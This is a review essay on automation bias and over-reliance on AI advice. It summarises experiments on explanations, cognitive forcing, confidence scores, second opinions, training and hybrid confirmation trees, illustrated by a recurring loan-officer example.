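Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgement, even when more accurate information contradicts it. It can lead the officer to reject a sound applicant because the screen shows "reject" (an error of commission) or to miss a forged payslip because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). An explanation can do little to prevent errors of omission, because there is no recommendation to explain.

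*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. Earlier researchers had attributed automation bias to too much trust, too little attention, and people's habit of minimizing mental effort. The harder it is to check that a machine is working properly, the more likely people are to trust it when they shouldn't. A more accurate machine can make this worse, because people see fewer failures and stop looking for them.

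Romeo and Conti conclude in their review that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often don't make decisions more accurate. They warn that explanations that are too technical, too demanding or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. This warning is useful but covers so many kinds of explanation that it would hardly help a designer choose one. The review also left out conference papers, in which computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations.

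In one version of this account, people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and so accept the advice without reading closely. The empty sentences that seemed to raise trust in the nutrition app fit this idea. If it is right, even a useless explanation should lead people to accept more wrong advice than no explanation would.

### Is checking worth the effort?

A person may also skip the check because the effort outweighs the benefit. Suppose someone earns 10 cents for each right answer and works with an AI that is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If she accepts all its advice, she earns an average of 8 cents per case. A check that caught every error and led her to the right answer would raise this to 10 cents, a gain of 2 cents. If she values the time and effort of checking at more than 2 cents, she does better to accept everything, including the wrong answers.

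An explanation that lowered the cost of checking from 3 cents to 1 would therefore reduce her over-reliance, and higher stakes would too. If she also lost 10 cents for each wrong answer, the check would be worth 4 cents. If there were no such penalty and the AI were wrong only 5 per cent of the time, the check would be worth half a cent, which may be why people check accurate machines less.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this trade-off as a rule. A person who wants to maximise her expected payoff accepts the AI's advice when

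**P(AI) ≥ P(person) − effort / (reward + penalty)**

P(AI) is the chance that the AI is right, and P(person) is the chance that she would be right if she worked out the answer herself. In the example, P(AI) is 0.8, P(person) is 1 and the reward is 10 cents with no penalty, so she accepts the advice once the effort costs 2 cents or more. Under the rule, people may sensibly follow an AI that is less accurate than they are. If a loan officer is right 60 per cent of the time alone and the model is right 74 per cent of the time, she should accept its advice even if thinking takes no effort. A chart could give her reason to reject the advice only by making her more accurate than the model on some identifiable group of applications.

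#### Five studies with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people respond to these costs and benefits. The 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot. Some participants also saw the AI's path to the exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

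| Study | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of the maze, and whether people saw a highlighted path | The path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, but not in small or medium ones |
| 2 | Highlighted path or a written list of moves | People over-relied less with the highlighted path, in both medium and large mazes |
| 3 | How obvious the path made the AI's mistakes | People over-relied less when the mistakes were more obvious |
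| 4 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | People over-relied less with the larger bonus |
| 5 | Choice between a full reward without an explanation and a smaller one with it | People gave up more of the reward for a highlighted path than for a written one, and more in medium mazes than in small ones |

The largest mazes measured 50 squares by 50. Without a path, participants had to solve the maze to check the recommended exit, but with one they could follow the line and see whether it crossed a wall. A maze of 10 squares by 10 was easy to solve, so the path saved almost no effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the path to help in medium mazes too, but it didn't.

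The written explanations gave the same information as the highlighted path, but as a list of moves such as "left, up, right, up". Readers had to trace each word onto the maze, and they accepted about as much wrong advice as people who saw no explanation. In the third study, one version of the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted any wrong advice, but the group was too small to show that nobody would.

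In the fifth study, people could earn 100 credits for solving a maze without an explanation, or fewer credits for solving one with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the smaller reward until people valued the two options equally. People were willing to give up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for a written one. They evidently noticed how much effort an explanation saved them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they barely read it.

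These results are good evidence that over-reliance is partly a choice, but weaker evidence about what a bank should show on screen, because every wrong recommendation in the mazes came with a visible mistake. The bonus result also combines people who saw paths with people who didn't, so it doesn't show that higher stakes make explanations more useful.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think this account also explains earlier failures. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, for instance, reading the AI's argument may have taken about as much effort as answering the question.

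#### Paying people to think

Holstein and colleagues varied the pay instead of the explanation. They asked 180 people to identify distorted images with help from an AI that displayed its confidence. Some earned 6 pence for every correct answer, however they reached it. Others earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a 3-pence bonus if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third group had the same base pay, but their bonus was 6 pence and applied only to images where the AI's confidence was low.

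The selective bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the joint results of people and AI. With the flat bonus, people pursued the extra money, which lowered accuracy. People respond to incentives to think for themselves, but they benefit only if the incentive applies to cases where their own judgement is likely to help.

### Can the user check the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people and AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. They compare the maze path to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding a way to colour a network with three colours so that no two connected points match can take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

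Feature weights don't let a loan officer verify a model's prediction. They can show her that existing debts lowered an applicant's score by 7, but this number describes the model. She needs to know whether the applicant will repay, which nobody can check yet. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. No explanation based on the contents of those applications could distinguish them.

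If, because of the chart, she checks the letter showing that the applicant has cleared those debts, she has verified that an input was wrong, but she still hasn't verified which decision is right.

Highlighting part of a text can be enough to verify an AI's answer to one question and useless for another. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that answers "Ulm" when asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that states this. A user can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If the AI instead calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the user has to read the whole review to discover the error, because the reviewer calls the film terrible at the end.

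Even a path through a maze may not be enough to check an AI's answer when the question is which of three exits is closest. A path to one exit shows that it is reachable but not that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld expect people to benefit only if they see the shortest path to each exit, though they haven't tested this.

#### How well the theory fits earlier experiments

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the explanations, such as feature weights for lending decisions, did not allow verification, and people working with the AI did not outperform the better of the two alone. In five, the explanations did allow verification, and people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other three, they did better together without verifiable explanations, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

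Fok and Weld's account may fit the evidence so well partly because they decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, in studies whose results were already known. Their test of success, complementary performance, also depends on how accurate people and the AI are on their own.

#### When the reason is absurd

An explanation that doesn't let users verify an AI's answer can still be useful if it reveals an obviously bad reason for that answer. Fok and Weld mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor who sees this still doesn't know whether the patient has cancer, but she has good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

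They accept that such cases can improve decisions but consider them rare, because an AI often gives bad advice for a believable reason. It may also give good advice for a bad reason, and someone who notices only the reason may reject a correct answer. Even if she doesn't, she has to work out the answer from scratch, so the explanation saves her no time.

Whether a loan officer should ignore a model's advice when its explanation looks suspicious depends on how often such advice is wrong. Suppose the explanation chart for some applicants gives the most weight to the day of the week they applied. If the model is right about only half of these applicants and the officer alone is right about 60 per cent, she gains ten correct decisions per hundred by ignoring the model. If the model is still right about 74 per cent, she loses fourteen. An explanation can therefore help even if it doesn't verify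 the answer, but only if the reasons people find suspicious tend to come with wrong advice.

### What the user already knows

The officer needs to know something about lending to see that the day of the week is a bad reason. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people use such knowledge. They use "intuition" to mean the beliefs and rules of thumb that people bring to a decision.

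Half of the 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with AI advice, thinking aloud the second time. For half the cases, they saw how much each fact or word had counted towards the AI's prediction. For the rest, they saw the two most similar people in the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The AI was right in 62.5 per cent of the cases.

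| | Alone | With feature weights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Correct answers, profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| AI wrong, person right at first: right again, income | | 42.9% | 50.0% |
| AI wrong, person right at first: right again, profession | | 41.2% | 75.0% |
| AI right, person wrong at first: corrected, income | | 70.6% | 66.7% |
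| AI right, person wrong at first: corrected, profession | | 72.2% | 58.3% |

Participants overrode the AI for three main reasons. Sometimes they already had a firm view of the answer. One ignored a prediction about a truck driver because he believed that drivers who haul private goods earn a lot. Others disagreed with how much weight the AI gave a particular fact, or saw signs that it was unreliable on that kind of case. People without a firm view tended to look for a flaw in the explanation and accept the advice if they found none.

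Knowledge did not always keep participants from following wrong advice. In the profession task, participants who saw highlighted words switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one ten times. In four of those cases, they disagreed with the explanation but still followed the advice. One participant complained that the highlights made them "think less".

The similar cases gave people a warning that was easier to use. In Chen and colleagues' figures, participants who saw similar cases made 78 decisions where the AI's advice was wrong. In 23 of these, the AI had also been wrong about both similar people, and participants answered 20 correctly. In another 33, the AI had been right about both, and participants answered only 9 correctly. When the AI's advice was right, it had never been wrong about both similar people, so this warning caused no false alarms.

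This result fits poorly with a strict version of Fok and Weld's theory. Participants who saw what happened to two similar people did better than either they or the AI did alone, even though those cases can't verify the answer for a third person. The similar cases also gave participants new evidence about incomes and professions because they included the true answers, whereas feature weights described only the model.

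The study was exploratory, and most participants had used machine learning tools often or considered themselves experts. Nobody saw the AI's advice without an explanation, so the study couldn't measure how much either kind added. The comparison between the two kinds is more informative because the same people used both.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful to how the model produced its output. The law students who trusted a bail model had read a plausible explanation whose rules misrepresented the model by leaving out race.

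A faithful explanation may not expose an error either. If a loan model gives too much weight to a low income, a faithful chart will have a long bar for income, which looks reasonable. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the user can verify the answer. For example, a program could solve a maze by trial and error and then present a tidy path as its reasoning. The path would misrepresent how the program found the exit, but a person could still check it. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn a system's strengths and weaknesses over time.

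#### How faithful does an explanation need to be?

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied faithfulness directly. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with highlights over the parts it had supposedly used. The highlights overlapped with the parts that really mattered by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for another 20 without feedback.

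People predicted the AI's answers less accurately when the highlights were 70 or 55 per cent faithful than when they were 100 per cent faithful, but no worse at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Even with perfectly faithful highlights, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Making a fairly faithful explanation slightly more faithful may therefore do little for its readers. The experiment measured how well people understood the AI, and someone who can predict its answers perfectly may still not know which are wrong.

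#### Wrong explanations for right advice

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested what happens when an AI's explanation doesn't match its advice. They asked 136 people, most of them with some knowledge of birds, to identify 12 birds before and after seeing an AI's answer, which was right for six of them. For half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the explanation didn't fit the species the AI had named.

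For example, the AI correctly identified a Nashville warbler but presented a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart as the most similar birds. It misidentified another bird as a yellow-breasted chat and showed three pictures of yellow-breasted chats. Other participants saw written descriptions instead of pictures.

Morrison and colleagues call an explanation incorrect if it doesn't fit the AI's answer, but such an explanation can still be faithful to how the model reached that answer. The three unrelated birds may have been the ones the model rated most similar, in which case the mismatch could be a faithful sign that the model was confused.

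When the AI was right, people who had first misidentified the bird were more likely to accept its answer if the explanation matched it. This effect was stronger among non-experts. When the AI was wrong, pictures that matched its answer made people less likely to keep their own correct answer, but written descriptions had no reliable effect. A mismatch could make people less likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was wrong or right, as Fok and Weld feared.

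| Correct answers by non-experts | Explanation fits the AI's answer | Explanation doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 49.3% | 36.7% |
| Similar pictures | 48.8% | 42.9% |

Experts resisted wrong advice better than non-experts did, and experts working with the AI outperformed both experts alone and the AI alone, even when the explanations didn't fit. This supports the idea that people need their own knowledge to judge an explanation.

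The experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the model had been correct on about 86 per cent of the images from which the researchers chose. If mismatches were as likely with right answers as with wrong ones in ordinary use, most mismatches would cast doubt on correct answers.

Bad explanations may also do lasting harm. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people identified architectural styles with an AI's help. Those who had seen incorrect explanations did worse when they later worked without the AI.

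### Which account fits the evidence best?

In the maze experiments, written lists of moves made little difference to over-reliance. This fits the account that people weigh the effort of checking, because the lists were hard to use. If people treated any explanation as a sign of competence, the lists should have increased over-reliance. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it could have missed a small effect. Still, reassurance from an explanation's mere presence seems to explain why trust ratings rise better than it explains why people miss errors.

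People over-relied less when a bonus made a right answer worth more, which is also evidence against treating automation bias as a fixed habit. They may still accept advice by default unless they have a good reason not to. Romeo and Conti include the difficulty of checking advice among the causes of automation bias, so their account overlaps with the one based on effort.

In the experiments with apartment prices, even a simple formula based on two facts didn't help people correct the model's worst mistakes. Effort alone can't explain this, since the formula was easy to read. Fok and Weld's theory explains it more easily, because the formula doesn't let anyone check what the apartment sold for.

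The cost-benefit account has the strongest experimental support. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied effort and pay directly, and they preregistered their predictions for four of the five studies. The account can also cover much of what the others explain if the value of a check depends on how likely it is to catch an error. That likelihood is high for a maze path and rises with the user's knowledge.

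The loan officer's chart may not be worth reading, even if it takes only a moment. In the example with a 20 per cent error rate and 10 cents per right answer, suppose the chart helps her correct one error in ten and never misleads her. Reading it would then earn her, on average, a fifth of a cent per application. If her time and effort are worth even half a cent to her, she does better to ignore it.

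## Which interface changes reduce over-reliance?

Several changes reduce over-reliance, but most also make people reject more good advice, so the number of correct decisions barely changes. A plain chart may not be worth a loan officer's time, so designers have tried making her think before she sees the advice, showing her the model's confidence level, withholding the recommendation, and involving a second person.

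### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they can accept AI advice. Hospitals used the idea before AI researchers did, for instance in checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which a doctor pauses before settling on a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 online workers. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

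In the plain versions, the AI's suggestion appeared at once, with figures for how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. The forcing versions gave the same explanation but changed when people saw it:

- **Deciding first:** people chose without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Waiting:** for 30 seconds, the screen showed only a message that the AI was processing the image.
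- **Asking:** the suggestion stayed hidden until people clicked a button to see it.

| | No AI | Plain explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people catch more of the AI's errors, though they still did far worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly. Overall, forcing hardly changed how often people found the right ingredient, because its two effects nearly cancelled out. Success rose by 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, but the totals imply that it fell by about 5 points, from about 72 to about 67 per cent, on the three-quarters where the AI was right.

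People probably got better at telling right advice from wrong, even though their accuracy stayed the same. A bank might still want the change if a bad loan costs it much more than a lost customer.

#### Who benefited, and who minded

Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2 to 11 per cent among people above the median. Among those below it, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. They warn that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups. But on the simpler measure of finding the right ingredient, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent.

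On average, participants found the forcing designs more complex than the plain ones, but did not trust or like them significantly less. The evidence for the common claim that people like the most effective designs least is correlational. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to report less trust in the system and less wish to use it, but their lower trust may be a sensible response to catching the AI's mistakes. The clearest sign of a real drawback is that people with a high need for cognition, who gained most from forcing, rated their trust at 3.56 out of 5 with it and 3.89 without.

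A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM expects professionals in medicine or law to be more willing to accept interfaces that require extra effort. He thinks users of consumer apps typically abandon such systems, even if the effort improves their decisions.

#### Later tests

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice has since had mixed results. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict which students would drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. The odds of accepting its wrong predictions were about 1.6 times as high for people who had to decide first as for people who saw the advice immediately. Those who decided first also took longer, 16.4 minutes on average compared with 13.8. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance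 in either condition.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had spent time on their own answer were more open to the AI's. The number of options may also matter. With only two, many people will make the same mistake as the AI and take the match as confirmation. Shared mistakes would have been rarer in the meal experiment, where people chose from about ten ingredients.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* supports the opposite conclusion. Laypeople in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, and wrong advice from an AI harmed their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement. The disagreement matters for research as well as design, because the two-step protocol that most researchers use to measure reliance also makes participants decide first, and so may change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

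Another form of forcing is to ask people questions about the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with 214 people who reviewed a language model's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before judging the draft, some people had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest answered no questions. People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those who considered changes accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group without questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more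 helpful.

A gentler method is to leave out part of the explanation so that people have to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and another 210 correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Both tasks have answers that people can check, so a full explanation should help more than a partial one because it makes checking easier.

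### Showing how confident the AI is

A confidence score takes the user almost no time to read. A loan officer would see "reject, 58 per cent confident" on one file and "reject, 90 per cent confident" on the next.

A confidence score has to be calibrated to help the user, which means that the model is right on 90 per cent of the files marked 90 per cent. The score also has to vary from file to file. If a model is right 74 per cent of the time, showing "74 per cent" beside every recommendation would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the user choose which ones to doubt.

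Suppose the model accurately gives 50 of 100 applications a confidence score of 90 per cent and the other 50 a score of 58 per cent. It gets 45 right in the first half and 29 in the second, for a total of 74. The officer is right 60 per cent of the time on her own, so she follows the model on the first 50 files and decides the rest herself. She gets 75 right, one more than if she had followed every recommendation. If the two scores were swapped, the same rule would give her 59 right, 15 fewer than following every recommendation. She gains little from accurate scores because she is only slightly better than the model on its weaker half. If she also found those files harder, she would gain nothing, as happened when Zhang and colleagues compared confidence scores with explanations.

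In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how misleading confidence labels affect people. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then revise their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label was accurate on eight puzzles, with high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. It was reversed on seven and medium on the other five.

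| | Accurate label | Misleading label |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after seeing the advice | +20 points | +2 points |
| Odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Odds of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

If these are simple odds, people with accurate labels corrected about 65% of their mistakes when the AI gave the right answer, and gave up about 12% of their right answers when it gave a wrong one. With misleading labels, they corrected only about 14% of their mistakes and gave up about 32% of their right answers. RAIR and RSR would then sum to about 1.5 with accurate labels and 0.8 with misleading ones. A sum below 1 means that people followed wrong advice more often than right advice, which is worse than ignoring the label and following the AI at random.

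The 20-point improvement is closer to an upper limit than to what a real system would achieve, because the accurate labels in this experiment separated right from wrong advice perfectly. Even a well-calibrated model will be wrong in one in ten of the cases it marks at 90 per cent. Every participant saw a label with the advice, so the experiment can't show whether a label is better than none. Everyone also solved the same puzzles in the same order, and the puzzles with accurate labels may have been easier or harder than the rest.

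Users are unlikely to notice an inaccurate confidence score on their own. On a four-point scale, participants rated the usefulness of advice labelled high-confidence at 2.48 and advice labelled low-confidence at 1.87. Whether the label was accurate made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A company that tuned its scores to please users would therefore raise them.

Exaggerating an AI's confidence can improve decisions in some settings, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge, citing work by Vodrahalli and colleagues. This makes sense where people reject too much good advice, because the exaggeration leads them to follow the AI more often. It would do harm in cases where the AI is wrong.

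Accurate confidence scores could also reduce the burden of cognitive forcing. Both Buçinca and colleagues and Spillner and colleagues suggest adding the extra step only in selected cases, such as those where the AI is unsure. An officer would then make her own decision first on perhaps a quarter of her files, and the bank would need to trust the scores to select the right ones.

### Evidence for and against each option

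In a 2023 paper, *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed removing the AI's recommendation. He argued that recommendations take control away from people and, even when explained, don't fit how people make decisions, which is by considering and testing several possibilities. In his alternative, "evaluative AI", the user says which option she is considering and the system shows the evidence for and against it.

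The loan officer's screen would no longer show "reject". If she selected "will repay", she would see the clean payment record as evidence for repayment and the low income and existing debts as evidence against it. She could then select "will default" and see the same facts as evidence for or against default.

One way to calculate such evidence is a measure called weight of evidence:

**weight of evidence = log [ P(fact | option is true) / P(fact | option is false) ]**

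If half of defaulters had heavy debts when they applied, but only a quarter of people who repaid did, heavy debts are twice as common among defaulters. The logarithm of that ratio is positive, so heavy debts count as evidence for default. A fact equally common in both groups has a weight of zero.

In a 2024 paper, *Towards the New XAI*, Miller and several colleagues tested a system that shows evidence for and against each option. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation, or an explanation alone. However, under-reliance was slightly higher than with the recommendation. This is one of the more encouraging results for an alternative to plain explanations, though the team that proposed the idea also ran the test.

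Results from related designs are mixed. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues found that people were better at judging flawed arguments when an AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it told them what was wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, two-sided explanations made people doubt the AI more but did not make them significantly more accurate. However, those explanations accompanied a recommendation, which is what Miller objects to.

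When an interface shows weighted evidence but no recommendation, users can often work out the recommendation by adding up the weights, which leaves them with the same advice after more reading. Users who don't do this lose the benefit of the recommendation whenever the model is more accurate than they are. An officer who is right 60 per cent of the time, for example, would need the evidence to raise her accuracy by 14 percentage points to match the 74 per cent she could get by always following the model. The design suits people who already know enough to weigh the evidence well.

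### Asking for a second opinion

Another option is to show what somebody else thinks. The officer would see "AI: reject" and, beside it, "Colleague: approve".

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three preregistered experiments in which online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first, with 428 people, some participants always saw another worker's judgement next to the AI's. They accepted the AI's wrong advice less often but also rejected its correct advice more often, especially when the other worker often disagreed with the AI. Their accuracy did not change significantly, but they took longer over each review and felt more confident in the decisions they got right. A second experiment with 516 people gave similar results whether the screen attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

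A second opinion often contradicts good advice. Suppose the officer's colleague is also right 60 per cent of the time, and his mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Over 100 applications, the colleague will disagree with about 30 of the model's 74 right recommendations and about 16 of its 26 wrong ones. His disagreement is evidence against the model, since he objects to a larger share of its wrong recommendations. But the model is still right in about two-thirds of the disputes, so an officer who overruled it whenever the colleague disagreed would make about 14 fewer correct decisions than one who always followed it.

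In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Among everyone given this option, over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose much as before, but without the extra time. Among those who asked at least once, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance when the second opinion agreed with the AI fairly often. This is promising, but people who choose to ask may differ from people who don't. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by comparing those who asked with similar participants in the control group.

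In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods with positive effects. For second opinions that always appear on the screen, Lu and colleagues' results support the more modest claim that people rely less on the AI.

### Training and feedback

Designers can also prepare the user instead of changing the interface. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn et al., 2024) compared the two approaches in preregistered experiments with 1,511 people, varying how interpretable the model was and whether people learned the right answer after each prediction. Interpretability did not reliably raise trust, while outcome feedback had a larger and more consistent effect. Both had only modest effects on how well people performed. This is a more direct test than the pooled analysis, in which feedback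 seemed to make explanations more useful, and it suggests that feedback alone won't improve accuracy much.

Telling people where the AI fails looks more useful. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human-AI performance in a dynamic control task* (2025), Rieger and colleagues told some participants about a specific weakness of the AI supporting them. These participants performed better than those who had the same support without the warning, particularly when the AI made a mistake. The warning also didn't reduce their trust in the AI once they had used it.

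For the loan officer, such a warning might read, "This model does not account for debts the applicant has cleared in the past month." She then knows which files to check and what to look for, whereas with the bar chart she has to discover this herself. The warning takes a minute of training and perhaps a few seconds on each file. But someone has to know the weakness first, and many of a model's errors don't follow a pattern that can be described in a sentence.

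General warnings are less successful. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Delft, includes an experiment in which people practised "debugging" an AI that detected fake reviews. The exercise was meant to make them more critical. Afterwards they relied on the AI less, but not more appropriately, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses so early.

In another experiment, He and two colleagues gave 249 people logical reasoning questions and found that those who overrated their own performance rejected too much of the AI's good advice. People who do badly at a task often overrate themselves, a tendency known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. A tutorial designed to help people judge their own skill corrected these self-assessments, and the people who had overrated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately. Explanations of the AI's reasoning did not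 help. The tutorial may have harmed people who had underrated themselves, so a company that gave it to all its staff might undo some of the benefit. It is also a remedy for under-reliance, and He concludes that over-reliance needs different training because it tends to come from misjudging the AI's competence, while under-reliance tends to come from misjudging one's own.

### Judging independently

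With all these designs, one person still has to decide whether to believe the AI. A hybrid confirmation tree removes that decision. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and the majority wins.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets, which cover more than 41,000 decisions on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. For each case, it paired up people who had judged the case without help and calculated what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 overall. Four of the datasets also included AI advice with explanations, in 16 versions. The tree did better than 11 of these, about as well as two,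 and worse than three. The three that beat it came from Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, in which people on their own did barely better than chance and so made poor tie-breakers.

If everyone's errors are independent and the two people are equally accurate, the tree's accuracy is

**p·a + p·(1 − a)·p + (1 − p)·a·p**

where *p* is the accuracy of each person and *a* is the accuracy of the AI. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the other two, only one of them is right and the second person takes the correct side. With the loan officer's 60 per cent and the model's 74 per cent, the tree would be right about 72 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the model alone. If the officers were right 80 per cent of the time, the tree would reach 88 per cent.

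The tree does not reduce over-reliance in the usual sense, because when the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice. Its advantage came from the more common cases where the AI was right.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | AI advice | Hybrid confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer matched the AI's | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer rejected the AI's | 80% | 47% |

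People given advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not the AI was right. Tie-breakers had no first answer to defend, so they sided with the AI much more often. But they were hardly better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, since the two figures in each column add up to 1.14 for advice and 1.18 for the tree. On these averages, siding with the AI in every disagreement would have done about as well as the tree. A bank that wants a human to decide every disputed loan may still prefer the tree, and Berger and colleagues argue that officers who keep making their own judgements are less likely to lose their skill.

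The tree's main drawback is that it takes more staff time. It required a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, while ordinary AI advice never requires one. Berger and colleagues propose reserving the most skilled people for this role. People in the least accurate third were about 17 points more accurate than with AI advice when a top performer broke their ties, but about 1 point less accurate when the tie-breaker was as weak as they were.

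The comparison is also calculated from old data, and the people who served as tie-breakers did not know they were settling a dispute. A senior loan officer who receives only contested files would know that a colleague and the model had disagreed. She might work harder on those files, or guess which answer came from the model and defer to it.

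## Do trained professionals rely on explained AI more appropriately?

Professional training doesn't reliably make people better at using explained AI. The best evidence on professionals comes from medicine, where explanations have seldom helped clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies of whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

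Earlier experiments gave reasons to expect doctors to rely on AI more appropriately than online workers do. People who knew about birds resisted wrong advice better than people who didn't, and a doctor should similarly be able to recognise a medically absurd reason that an online worker would miss.

### Bad reasons on the screen

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians notice such reasons, in a study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Malcom and Smith describe the experiment in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who made diagnoses from descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The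 Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations and 231 did not. Each explanation was a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, including one that rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over. Biased models cut accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62 per cent. Adding heatmaps did not reverse this drop, even when they highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

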